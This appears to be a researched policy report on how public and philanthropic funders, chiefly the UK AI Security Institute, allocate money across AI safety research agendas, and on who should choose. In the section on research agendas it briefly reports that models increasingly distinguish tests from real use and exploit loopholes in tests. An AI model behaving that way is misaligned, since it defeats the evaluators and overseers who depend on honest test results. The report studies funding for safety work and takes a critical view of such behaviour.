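# Allocating public funding across AI safety research agendas: the role of expert advisory committees

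## How governments fund AI safety research and what expert committees do

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or behaviour their makers did not intend. AI companies do much of it, and since 2023 several governments have also set up programmes for it. Some of the public money goes to universities and non-profits as grants, and some pays the staff of government institutes who study and test AI models.

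Nobody yet knows which kinds of safety research will matter most, and public budgets are too small to fund every kind generously. Ministers, officials and grant-making staff therefore have to choose, and they usually ask outside specialists to help. Some specialists advise a funder on its priorities for years, while others score a single batch of proposals. People disagree about how much of the choice should be left to these specialists.

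### Research agendas

A research agenda is a line of research with a shared problem and method, and it can include many projects. Interpretability is an agenda, for example, and a two-year study of how one language model stores facts about the world would be a project within it. Five agendas recur in public programmes.

Interpretability researchers study the vast set of numbers that determines a trained model's behaviour and try to work out how the model gets from a question to an answer. These numbers are set by a training process rather than by a programmer, so even the developers cannot tell what the model will do just by reading them.

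AI systems may become better than people at the tasks people give them, and people could then no longer check the work by redoing it. Oversight researchers look for ways a weaker overseer can still catch a stronger system's mistakes, for instance by having a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer.

Capability evaluation means testing what a system can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

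Some researchers prefer theoretical guarantees, which are mathematical arguments that a system will stay within stated limits, to tests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a programme to develop such guarantees in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes the programme's aim as combining machine learning and automated reasoning (software that derives conclusions by logical steps) in one system, so that people can verify the system's results by proof.

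The fifth agenda, societal resilience, concerns society rather than the AI system itself. Researchers study how hospitals, banks and power grids could keep working when AI fails or someone misuses it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside research, chose 20 projects for a programme of this kind, according to its *Grants* page.

These boundaries are conventions, and funders draw them differently. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, built its 2026 call around three aims. The first, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* notice, is to characterise and forecast misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A team could do this by testing the model or examining its internal workings. The distinction between an agenda and a project still matters, because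 an interpretability expert can judge which of two interpretability proposals is better, but deciding whether interpretability deserves more money than resilience requires a view on how AI will develop and which harms will come first. A specialist in either field may have no special insight into that.

### From budget to award

Public research funding follows a fairly standard process. A legislature or finance ministry sets a budget, and the funder picks priority areas within it. Staff then write a call for proposals and shortlist the applications. Experts review the shortlist, someone decides which projects to fund, and staff monitor the work until the grant ends.

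AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is a small and well-documented example. Its money ultimately comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry to which AISI belongs. DSIT's (2025) research budgets to 2029/2030 give AISI one line in a table that also covers the space agency and the weather service. DSIT set the institute's overall budget but left it to decide how much to spend on agendas such as interpretability and evaluation.

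AISI's staff named four security challenges as the fund's focus and published "problem books" and research statements describing the work they wanted. The call offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that fitted the institute's remit, had a clear path to practical effect and would not happen without the money.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which AISI promised to sort within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then had about two weeks to write a full application with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute, who helped strengthen it. AISI promised a decision within four weeks after that, so a successful team could get an answer roughly ten weeks after its first submission. The institute pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and holds regular progress meetings. Some schemes add a separate round of outside expert review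 before the decision, as AISI did in its larger Alignment Project, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Monitoring can also change the budget. DSIT has said it will move money away from programmes that underspend, for example because a call drew few applicants, and cut investments that do not deliver what it expected.

Most of the choice between agendas happens in the first three of these stages, before researchers submit proposals. For example, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, 2025), a non-profit that runs the research programme of Canada's AI Safety Institute, invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities for its second round of "Catalyst Projects". Each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. Davidson (2026) reported the following March, in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support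 sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, that eight projects had won a little over C$1 million between them. Under these rules, the reviewers could choose only among sociotechnical proposals, and a computer scientist who wanted to study the inner workings of neural networks could not apply as the lead.

AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), carried out its early stages in public. The sponsors first published a report on "critical AI challenges for national security". Then, according to Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, they asked what universities could do about those challenges. Academics could respond before the awards were made, but they were asked about their capabilities, after the list of problems had been published. The list emphasises AI that is reliable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators and secure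 in contested environments.

Priorities at this level also change with the government. In 2023 NSF opened a call devoted entirely to safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, citing AI systems' rapid growth, new abilities and entry into high-stakes use. NSF has since archived the call. Its overview of AI funding is now titled *Super Intelligence* and presents the investments as a means to new discoveries, their use by American business and US economic competitiveness. The web page doesn't set budgets, but applicants read it for hints about what the agency wants. When a funder lets a call lapse, an agenda can lose its funding even if no panel has found fault with it.

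A broad call for proposals postpones the choice between research agendas until review. AISI told Challenge Fund applicants that it would also consider good ideas outside its listed areas. In August 2026 NSF announced a dozen calls worth $1.5 billion across fields from astronomy to computing. According to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*, the agency described them as shorter, fewer and "portfolio-based", which means judging projects as a set and not one by one. When a call is that wide, reviewers who rank an evaluation project above a resilience project are choosing between agendas, even if they don't think of it that way. Funders can also borrow their priorities from lists that expert groups have drawn up, which brings in outside judgement at the start.

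### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

News reports and even funders themselves use "panel", "board" and "committee" loosely. Four separate bodies lie behind these words.

An expert advisory committee is a standing group of outside specialists that advises the funder on priorities and, in some schemes, on awards. It normally has no power to commit money.

A review panel serves for a single funding round, scores the proposals and then dissolves. The UK government's call for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, worth up to £40 million over six years, uses a typical one, although the call covers AI research in general and not only safety. According to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*, a peer review panel assesses the applications, and its chair, Raia Hadsell, is both an AI ambassador for DSIT and a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind.

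A selection board makes the final decision after the reviews are in. It can depart from the ranking for reasons no single reviewer could see, such as two strong proposals for nearly the same work or a budget that runs out halfway down the list.

A programme director is an employee of the funder who chooses and manages a set of projects toward a stated goal. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses programme directors, as does DARPA, which calls them "program managers". Directors may consult experts, but their decisions do not depend on a panel's score. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/2026 to £400 million in 2029/2030.

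Mixing these up leads to mistakes about who decided what. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes the Alignment Project as "led by" its expert advisory board, whereas AISI's page for *The Alignment Project* names the board among the project's supporters. Readers who relied on the article would hold the board responsible for the grants, while those who relied on AISI's page would look to AISI.

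Some expert bodies do not allocate funding. The best-known in AI safety is the Expert Advisory Panel to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, have nominated members to the panel.

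The panel comments on drafts, a role Bengio and colleagues describe as "technical feedback only". Subject specialists read early versions, and then the panel reads a consolidated draft, as do a group of senior researchers and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers have full discretion over the text, including which comments to adopt, and the Chair has final responsibility for it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and the report can note dissenting views if the disagreement persists. The report does not recommend policies or grants.

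The International AI Safety Report may affect what governments fund, because it is meant to inform the people who set priorities. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team consulted others and then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The team explained that evidence is scarcest at the frontier and that other bodies, such as a new UN scientific panel, look at the wider questions. An official who used only the 2026 edition to set research priorities would start from a list without those four topics.

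### What governments spend

National funding totals are hard to compare because one country counts the salaries of a testing institute while another counts grants to universities. The term "AI security" can also mean either research on AI models or new tools for defending computer networks.

The United Kingdom has the clearest figures. DSIT budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025/2026 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/2030, which it said was enough "to maintain current operations". That is less than one per cent of what UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, receives. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), half of what DSIT had planned for the institute over the four years to 2029/2030. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers,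 so its yearly value is uncertain. It listed testing, research and technical standards as the purpose and did not mention grants. Much of AISI's budget pays for staff rather than outside projects. DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff, who have tested over 30 advanced models.

Headlines about the same Budget gave larger sums. The trade association techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), put the AI security package at over £415 million. Under a third of that goes to AISI. The rest goes to a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a centre for finding software vulnerabilities (£70 million) and the first phase of a national cyber defence system (£60 million). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. All of this may make people safer from AI, but much of it pays for defences rather than research.

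In the United States, several agencies share the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and tests frontier models. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, unchanged from the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That money is part of the $55 million that Congress allotted to NIST's AI research, a figure from MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. A bill before the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the funding of the UK's AISI at almost six times CAISI's. The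 gap is wider in the official budgets, which are £60 million for AISI and $10 million for CAISI.

NSF is far bigger but has no single budget line for safety. Congress gave it $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026 after the White House had asked for a 57 per cent cut, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. A Senate bill for 2027 would keep it at that level, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Individual programmes give some sense of how much goes to safety. NSF awarded $10.9 million under its 2023 safety call, in partnership with the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. AI Forge is worth $40 million, according to the Department of War announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for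 a New Golden Age*.

NSF and NIST also gave $20 million to TRAILS, a four-university institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. TRAILS makes its own grants, and in August 2026 it divided just over $515,000 among five teams, in sums from $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026). So a university consortium, rather than the agencies that supplied the money, makes some of the choices between projects.

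Canada has gone further in handing over the choice of what to fund. The federal government pays its AI safety research money to CIFAR as a contribution (Government of Canada, *Grants and Contributions*), and CIFAR issues the calls for proposals. The research programme is worth C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, the programme's first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In February 2026 it committed another C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the UK-led Alignment Project, each eligible for up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

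Spending on safety research alone is harder to estimate for Australia and the European Union. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of its industry department, joined the Alignment Project as a co-funder in February 2026. The EU pays for most of its research through Horizon Europe, which covers every field of science and tends to fund safety work through broader AI calls. Private funding is sizeable compared with these public sums. OpenAI alone pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, which is three quarters of what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026.

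## How the UK's AI Security Institute chose its grants

AISI opened three grant schemes between October 2024 and July 2025. Two of them, the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the much larger Alignment Project, have a public record detailed enough to follow an application from submission to award. AISI published the rules beforehand and the results afterwards, but no scores or minutes. The record therefore shows who could stop a proposal at each stage more clearly than how they used that power.

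### What the Alignment Project asked for

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful side effects. Other organisations supplied part of the money. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the founding partners as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

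Universities and non-profits could win grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the coalition would consider larger sums. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments. Companies could apply too, but private investors in the coalition might take an equity stake in them in return.

Applicants had to address either how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even when it tries to, or how to build systems that do not try. Under these headings, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups open questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that researchers could go straight to the part relevant to their field. The disciplines and topics included information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, cognitive science, and benchmark design, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens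 £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*.

AISI described some areas in much more detail than others. It asked readers not to take this as a ranking, because the detail mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. Even so, researchers had an easier start if AISI had listed worked-out subproblems for their field. AISI also accepted proposals outside its list if they were relevant to either problem, and pointed applicants to the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

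Under this framing, a societal resilience project would have struggled to qualify, however good it was. Among projects that did fit, AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, quick and long-term results, or large teams and lone researchers, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its document of answers to applicants. Reviewers therefore had to make those trade-offs without published weights.

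### The first cut

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier works. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one.

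AISI set five criteria:

- Relevance: the project fits the programme's objectives, defines its problem clearly, and advances the priority areas, fills a gap in knowledge or gives policymakers something they can use.
- Feasibility: the plan has clear objectives and methods, and the team could realistically finish it with the time and money requested.
- Innovation: the approach is new and goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
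- Actionability: the project will produce tangible outputs, and the team has a plan for getting them to people who can apply them.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to do the work, and its budget is reasonable.

The innovation test affects the mix of research that gets funded. A team that wanted to repeat someone else's alignment experiment to check the result would have had trouble passing the test as worded.

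A proposal had to pass all five criteria, but that rule gave reviewers no way to choose if, for example, 200 proposals passed and there was money for only 60. AISI's answers to applicants partly explain how it chose. Asked which criterion was most decisive, it replied that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically" and that relevance, feasibility and practical impact, along with technical soundness and novelty, gave a proposal the best chance. It also said it would shortlist proposals according to how likely they were to eventually win funding. The first reviewers were therefore partly predicting what a later panel would want, which is closer to ranking proposals than to applying a pass mark.

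Staff at the AI Security Institute first checked that applicants were eligible and ran legal and financial checks. The institute's own Research Sponsors then judged the eligible applications against the criteria.

The sponsors probably had little time for each proposal. In UK AISI's *How to apply*, the deadline was 10 September 2025 and the results of this stage were due on 17 September. More than 800 applications arrived, which would have come to nearly a million words if all of them had used their full word allowance. The sponsors could have started reading when the portal opened on 30 July, but applicants tend to submit near the deadline. AISI may also have overrun the timetable, which would have given them longer.

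### Redrafting, the panel and the board

As in the Challenge Fund, each shortlisted team then worked on a full application with a Research Sponsor whom AISI had matched to its topic. AISI scheduled four weeks for this and told applicants to expect about three. Sponsors advised on scope, methods, risks and budget, and did a final check before the team submitted. AISI later said this work sharpened each team's plan, costs and "theory of change" (its account of how the research would lead to the hoped-for result).

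This help probably made the proposals better, but it also meant that the next reviewers read documents the funder had helped to write. They would have found it hard to tell how much of a proposal's strength came from the applicants' idea and how much from the sponsor. AISI recognised part of this problem. It kept a project's sponsor off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", and barred sponsors from telling applicants the outcome. Keeping sponsors off the panel stopped them from arguing for a favoured team in the last round, but they had already decided in the first round which teams the panel would see.

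The assessment panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" made the decisions. Elsewhere in the same document, the final decision rests with a "review committee", and the February 2026 announcement credits "expert reviewers and a moderation board". These terms probably refer to the same people. None of the documents names them or shows how many came from outside the institute, so a panel independent of the Research Sponsors could still have consisted of their colleagues.

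Each funder in the coalition could also review and score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that AISI's panel rated highly might still have appealed to some funders and not to others.

CIFAR is the only member whose part in the round can be seen in any detail. Its four projects are all led from Canadian universities, and Brooks counts them among the sixteen in CIFAR's own AI safety programme. One uses game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Another examines whether corrective training after a model's release can be trusted as a safety mechanism. A third uses simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn, and the last adapts statistical tools for rare events to failures too uncommon for ordinary tests to catch. The grants run for one year, with a possible second. Brooks does not explain how CIFAR picked these four.

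### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI aimed to tell shortlisted applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025. It announced the awards in February 2026, though the winners may have heard earlier.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and the coalition funded 60 of those, or about three in five. At least seven in eight applications were therefore rejected at the staff stage, before the formal panel met, some because they were ineligible and the rest because the sponsors judged other proposals better. These made up about 94% of all rejections.

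The sixty projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applications had come from five times as many countries. The difference could reflect where alignment researchers work, or a preference among reviewers or funders. AISI did not break down the applications by country, so the published figures are not enough to tell which.

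While the round was under way, the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million by February. The new partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the extra £12 million. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its grant increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the round could support, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one.

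If that is right, the size of the budget partly determined which projects were funded. Spread evenly across 60 projects, £27 million comes to £450,000 each. At that rate, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the late money for the other 27. The real split was surely different, because grants varied in size and the total may include computing credits. Still, the late money made some difference, and for some teams near the cut-off it may have mattered as much as the panel's opinion of them.

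AISI picked out three awards to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, with colleagues, are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Part of their project concerns what such a system should remember and what it should forget.
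- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

### What the advisers were there to do

The Alignment Project has an expert advisory board of seven. The government named the same members at the launch and again in February:

- Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal
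- Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and the Simons Institute
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research
- Sydney Levine, Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University

UK AISI says the advisers' job is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The February press release described the project as "led by" them, which may be where Computer Weekly got the phrase. The application documents don't support that description. The advisers have no role in any selection stage that AISI describes, and the documents mention them only when describing support for winners, who might get help from researchers "drawn from our expert advisors".

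The documents do not show whether the advisers helped write the priority areas, saw any proposals, or sat on the panel or the board as individuals. They also do not show how often the advisers meet, or whether AISI has to respond to their advice. The most natural reading is that the advisers influence priorities but have no part in awards.

Even that influence is hard to find in the first round. Applicants needed the priority areas on launch day, when the government also announced the board, so the board must have given any advice on them earlier. Goldwasser and Lincoln praise the project on its website for seeking provable guarantees, which suits a list that starts from theory. But AISI may simply have invited people who already agreed with its approach. AISI had promised future versions of the priority areas, and a second round would have been the obvious place to look for the board's advice.

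### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI gave outsiders far more of the work in its earlier scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which focused on societal resilience. It announced the grants at the Seoul AI Summit in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and describes the scheme as the first it delivered.

UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* describes a plan to make around 20 exploratory awards and then invite bids for bigger ones. The call was open from 15 October to 26 November 2024, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice on a business advice website for Northern Ireland. Winners would get up to £200,000 for a year's work.

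Two parts of UKRI ran the evaluation: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that over 150 external reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then judged the shortlist on merit and potential impact. Siân John, a member of EPSRC and the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI made the final selection of 20 projects, which together could have cost at most £4 million.

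The grants support varied projects. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, is working with a partner on the safe use of AI in high-hazard industries. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is designing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, and a team at Ulster University is studying AI agents in judicial decisions. A group at Oxford is working on a more technical problem, how to test and certify AI agents that operate a computer. Every award includes at least one British organisation, although the call was also open to applicants abroad.

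| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Who made the shortlist | over 150 external reviewers | AISI's Research Sponsors |
| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27%) | 101 (about 13%) |
| Who assessed the shortlist | panel chaired by Siân John | panel without the Research Sponsors; each funder could also score |
| Who made the final decision | AISI | selection board |
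| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |

In both schemes the first cut removed most of the applicants. Independent reviewers made that cut for the systemic grants, and AISI chose only among the proposals they had approved. In the Alignment Project, AISI's own experts made it, and later reviewers saw only the proposals that passed. A misjudged application had no obvious second chance, and AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback that might have helped them spot a mistake.

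The last stage is harder to compare. AISI funded 20 of the 82 shortlisted systemic proposals but did not announce how many the panel had recommended. If the panel ranked the proposals and AISI took the top 20, the panel in effect chose the grants, whereas if the panel approved, say, 40 and AISI picked a balanced set from those, AISI chose them. AISI described the result as a "portfolio" covering "a diverse range of focus areas", which fits the second possibility slightly better, but funders tend to describe any set of grants that way.

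AISI has not explained why it changed the method, but there are several plausible reasons. Few people specialise in alignment, and many of the best outside reviewers may have wanted to apply for grants themselves. By 2025 AISI also had an alignment team, whose members were arguably among the better-qualified judges in the country. Systemic safety, by contrast, covers medicine, law, finance and transport, which an institute of AI specialists could not assess alone. Speed may also have mattered, because organising 150 reviewers takes longer than having staff read applications for a week.

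### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. The government's press release and the page of priority areas included the same promise. The project's website now says that applications are closed and that AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer further academic grants. The notice is undated and gives no reason.

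One possible explanation is that the people who ran the project left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start an alignment research non-profit while remaining an adviser to AISI. He did not mention a second round.

The founding team of the non-profit, Resolution, also includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and more of that team are joining them. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the website of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The founders want to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, mostly for in-house research. They may also give some of the money to other groups, so people who helped run a public grant scheme could make private grants in the same field.

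Losing those staff would have made a second round difficult, because the Research Sponsors' work was central to the first, but that doesn't prove staffing was the cause. Money is another possible cause. DSIT had planned a smaller budget for AISI in 2026/2027 than the year before, and much of the first round's money came from partners who would have had to contribute again. The extra money the government announced for AISI in October 2026 came too late for a summer call.

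AISI's other schemes had closed by then. The Challenge Fund stopped taking applications on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data science centre at Cambridge, had described the larger systemic awards as planned for future rounds, but they seem not to have followed. In August 2025 AISI was encouraging unsuccessful systemic applicants to try the Alignment Project instead. As of early December 2026, the Alignment Project call that closed on 10 September 2025 appears to be the institute's most recent.

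AISI had told unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in a later round. But so far, the Research Sponsors' September 2025 decision has been final for the roughly 700 teams that were not shortlisted.

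## Four views on who should choose

Some people want outside reviewers to choose which research gets funded, and others want the funder's own staff to choose. In one AISI scheme, outside reviewers did most of the sifting, and in the next, AISI's own staff did. A third group wants appointees of an elected government to decide, and a fourth would divide the choice so widely that no one person's mistakes matter much.

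Most of these arguments come from older disputes over medicine, physics and military technology, fields with thousands of specialists spread across many universities. AI safety is a young field with few experts, many of whom work for the companies whose products they study, so an argument that holds for cancer research may need some changes before it applies to AI safety.

### Expert committees should decide

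Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, made the classic case in 1945. President Roosevelt had asked him how to carry the country's wartime research success into peacetime, and Bush replied with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which NSF (2023) has reissued.

Bush argued that new medicines and industries draw on basic knowledge, and that the useful knowledge often comes from unexpected fields. He thought progress on heart disease, for example, would probably come from discoveries in unrelated subjects. If so, an official who funds only work that plainly concerns the heart will miss much of what would help. Bush concluded that science advances through "the free play of free intellects", with researchers choosing their own subjects. He also wanted a separate agency for research, because departments with daily operations are under constant pressure to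 show quick results.

Under Bush's plan, the President would appoint about nine unpaid members, chosen for their interest in the work and their capacity to promote it. They would hire the director and appoint specialist divisions, after considering names from the National Academy of Sciences, and the divisions would recommend which institutions should do the research. Bush wanted the agency to answer to the President and Congress, but he would have left the content and method of research entirely to the universities. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, after years of debate. Carnegie Science describes Bush's model of public funding, independent research and merit review as the template for US science policy for the rest of the century.

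Britain has a similar tradition, the Haldane principle, named after the chair of a 1918 government inquiry. The Soft Machines blog post *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* separates a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, nobody outside science steers research. In the weak version, ministers set the strategy and peer reviewers choose the projects, which is roughly how recent governments have read the principle. Parliament put a form of it into law in 2017, stating that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The British Academy (2017), which represents the humanities and social sciences, welcomed the change because it would leave such decisions to people with the right expertise. The law applies the principle only to UKRI, so AISI, which sits inside a ministry,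 and ARIA, a separate agency, don't have to follow it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, consults experts twice. A panel called a study section, made up mostly of scientists from outside government, scores each application's scientific merit. A separate advisory council, which also has lay members, then considers the needs of the particular NIH institute, including whether it should fund more research of that kind. The institute's director gives final approval. According to the American Institute of Physics, only one of the 26 directors is a political appointee.

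Supporters of peer review point out that US-based scientists have won more than half of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine since it was introduced, according to *America’s research engine is not a political machine* (2026), an opinion piece in The Stanford Daily. The United States also spent more than other countries and attracted many of their best scientists, so the prizes are weaker evidence for peer review than they seem. Kate Marvel, a climate scientist who had left NASA over political interference, gave a more modest defence. "The system wasn’t perfect, but it wasn’t stupid," she told Nilsen and Freedman (2026), in *Researchers say this new Trump rule could destroy American science*.

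The NIH design is attractive for AI safety because interpretability specialists could judge interpretability proposals, and a mixed council could then argue about whether interpretability deserves more money than resilience. Staff now mostly settle that question when they write the call for proposals.

It is less clear that the council could do the job well. Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher who coined the phrase "the republic of science", argued in 1962 that nobody can judge all of science, but each scientist can judge neighbouring fields. Because these neighbourhoods overlap, a common standard spreads across the whole, and even distant fields can be compared. This may work for chemistry and biology, but in AI safety, a theorist who proves limits on what a program can do and a sociologist who studies hospital failures have few neighbours in common.

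Finding members would also be hard. Bush foresaw that the ablest people would have other jobs and would not leave them for a part-time public post. He proposed letting them keep those jobs, provided they took no pay from a profit-making institution that their own division funded. Under that rule, an employee of an AI company could help decide safety funding as long as the company received none of it. But a large AI company has little need for a £200,000 grant and far more at stake in which risks the public money is used to study, which the rule doesn't address.

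### Programme directors should decide, with experts advising

The best-known example of this approach is DARPA, which the US government set up in 1958. Its roughly one hundred programme managers come from universities, companies and other agencies and usually stay for three to five years. Managers must persuade the agency's leaders to approve a programme. They then write the call for proposals, take advice from expert reviewers and assemble the teams. They can also stop paying for work that stalls.

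George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, left a list of questions that managers still have to answer. What are you trying to do, in plain language? How do people do it today, and what is new in your approach? Who will care if it works? What are the risks, the cost and the timetable, and what tests will show success midway and at the end?

Supporters of this model argue that committees favour proposals that no reviewer strongly dislikes. Suppose seven reviewers score two proposals out of ten. Three think the first is brilliant and give it 9, while four think it is hopeless and give it 3, for an average of about 5.6. All seven think the second is decent and give it 6, so it wins. A programme director can back the first, knowing that most such bets will fail but a few may succeed well enough to make up for the rest.

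Directors can also fund projects that depend on each other, which no ranking of separate proposals can do. For example, one team can build a tool that a second team tests and a third uses. Because directors leave after a few years, they have less time to grow attached to a failing line of work.

Britain adopted much of this model when it set up ARIA, which began work in 2023. ARIA's programme directors publish a thesis, invite researchers to criticise it and then fund projects that would test it. David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme, argued that society should be able to demand the same kind of assurance from a powerful AI system as from a nuclear power station. In his proposal, people and AI systems together write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe there. An AI system must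 then prove that its plan stays within the model's safe limits, and a simpler program checks the proof before anyone acts on the plan.

ARIA gave the programme £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project shared among 60 teams. A review panel would probably not have put so much into one contested idea. Sceptics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough for the proof to mean much outside the model. A supporter of programme directors could accept that the sceptics may be right and still want the money spent, because several years of work on power grids would teach researchers more than further debate.

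Philanthropies can work this way too. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made one of the largest single offers of money for technical AI safety research. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), staff expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and more if they received enough good applications. They consulted technical advisers to draw up a list of 21 research areas. They starred the eight they were most eager to fund and marked three with a dagger to show that proposals would face a high bar.

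Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. For a small grant, some further information and a short video call would probably be enough. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund anything from computing costs to a new organisation.

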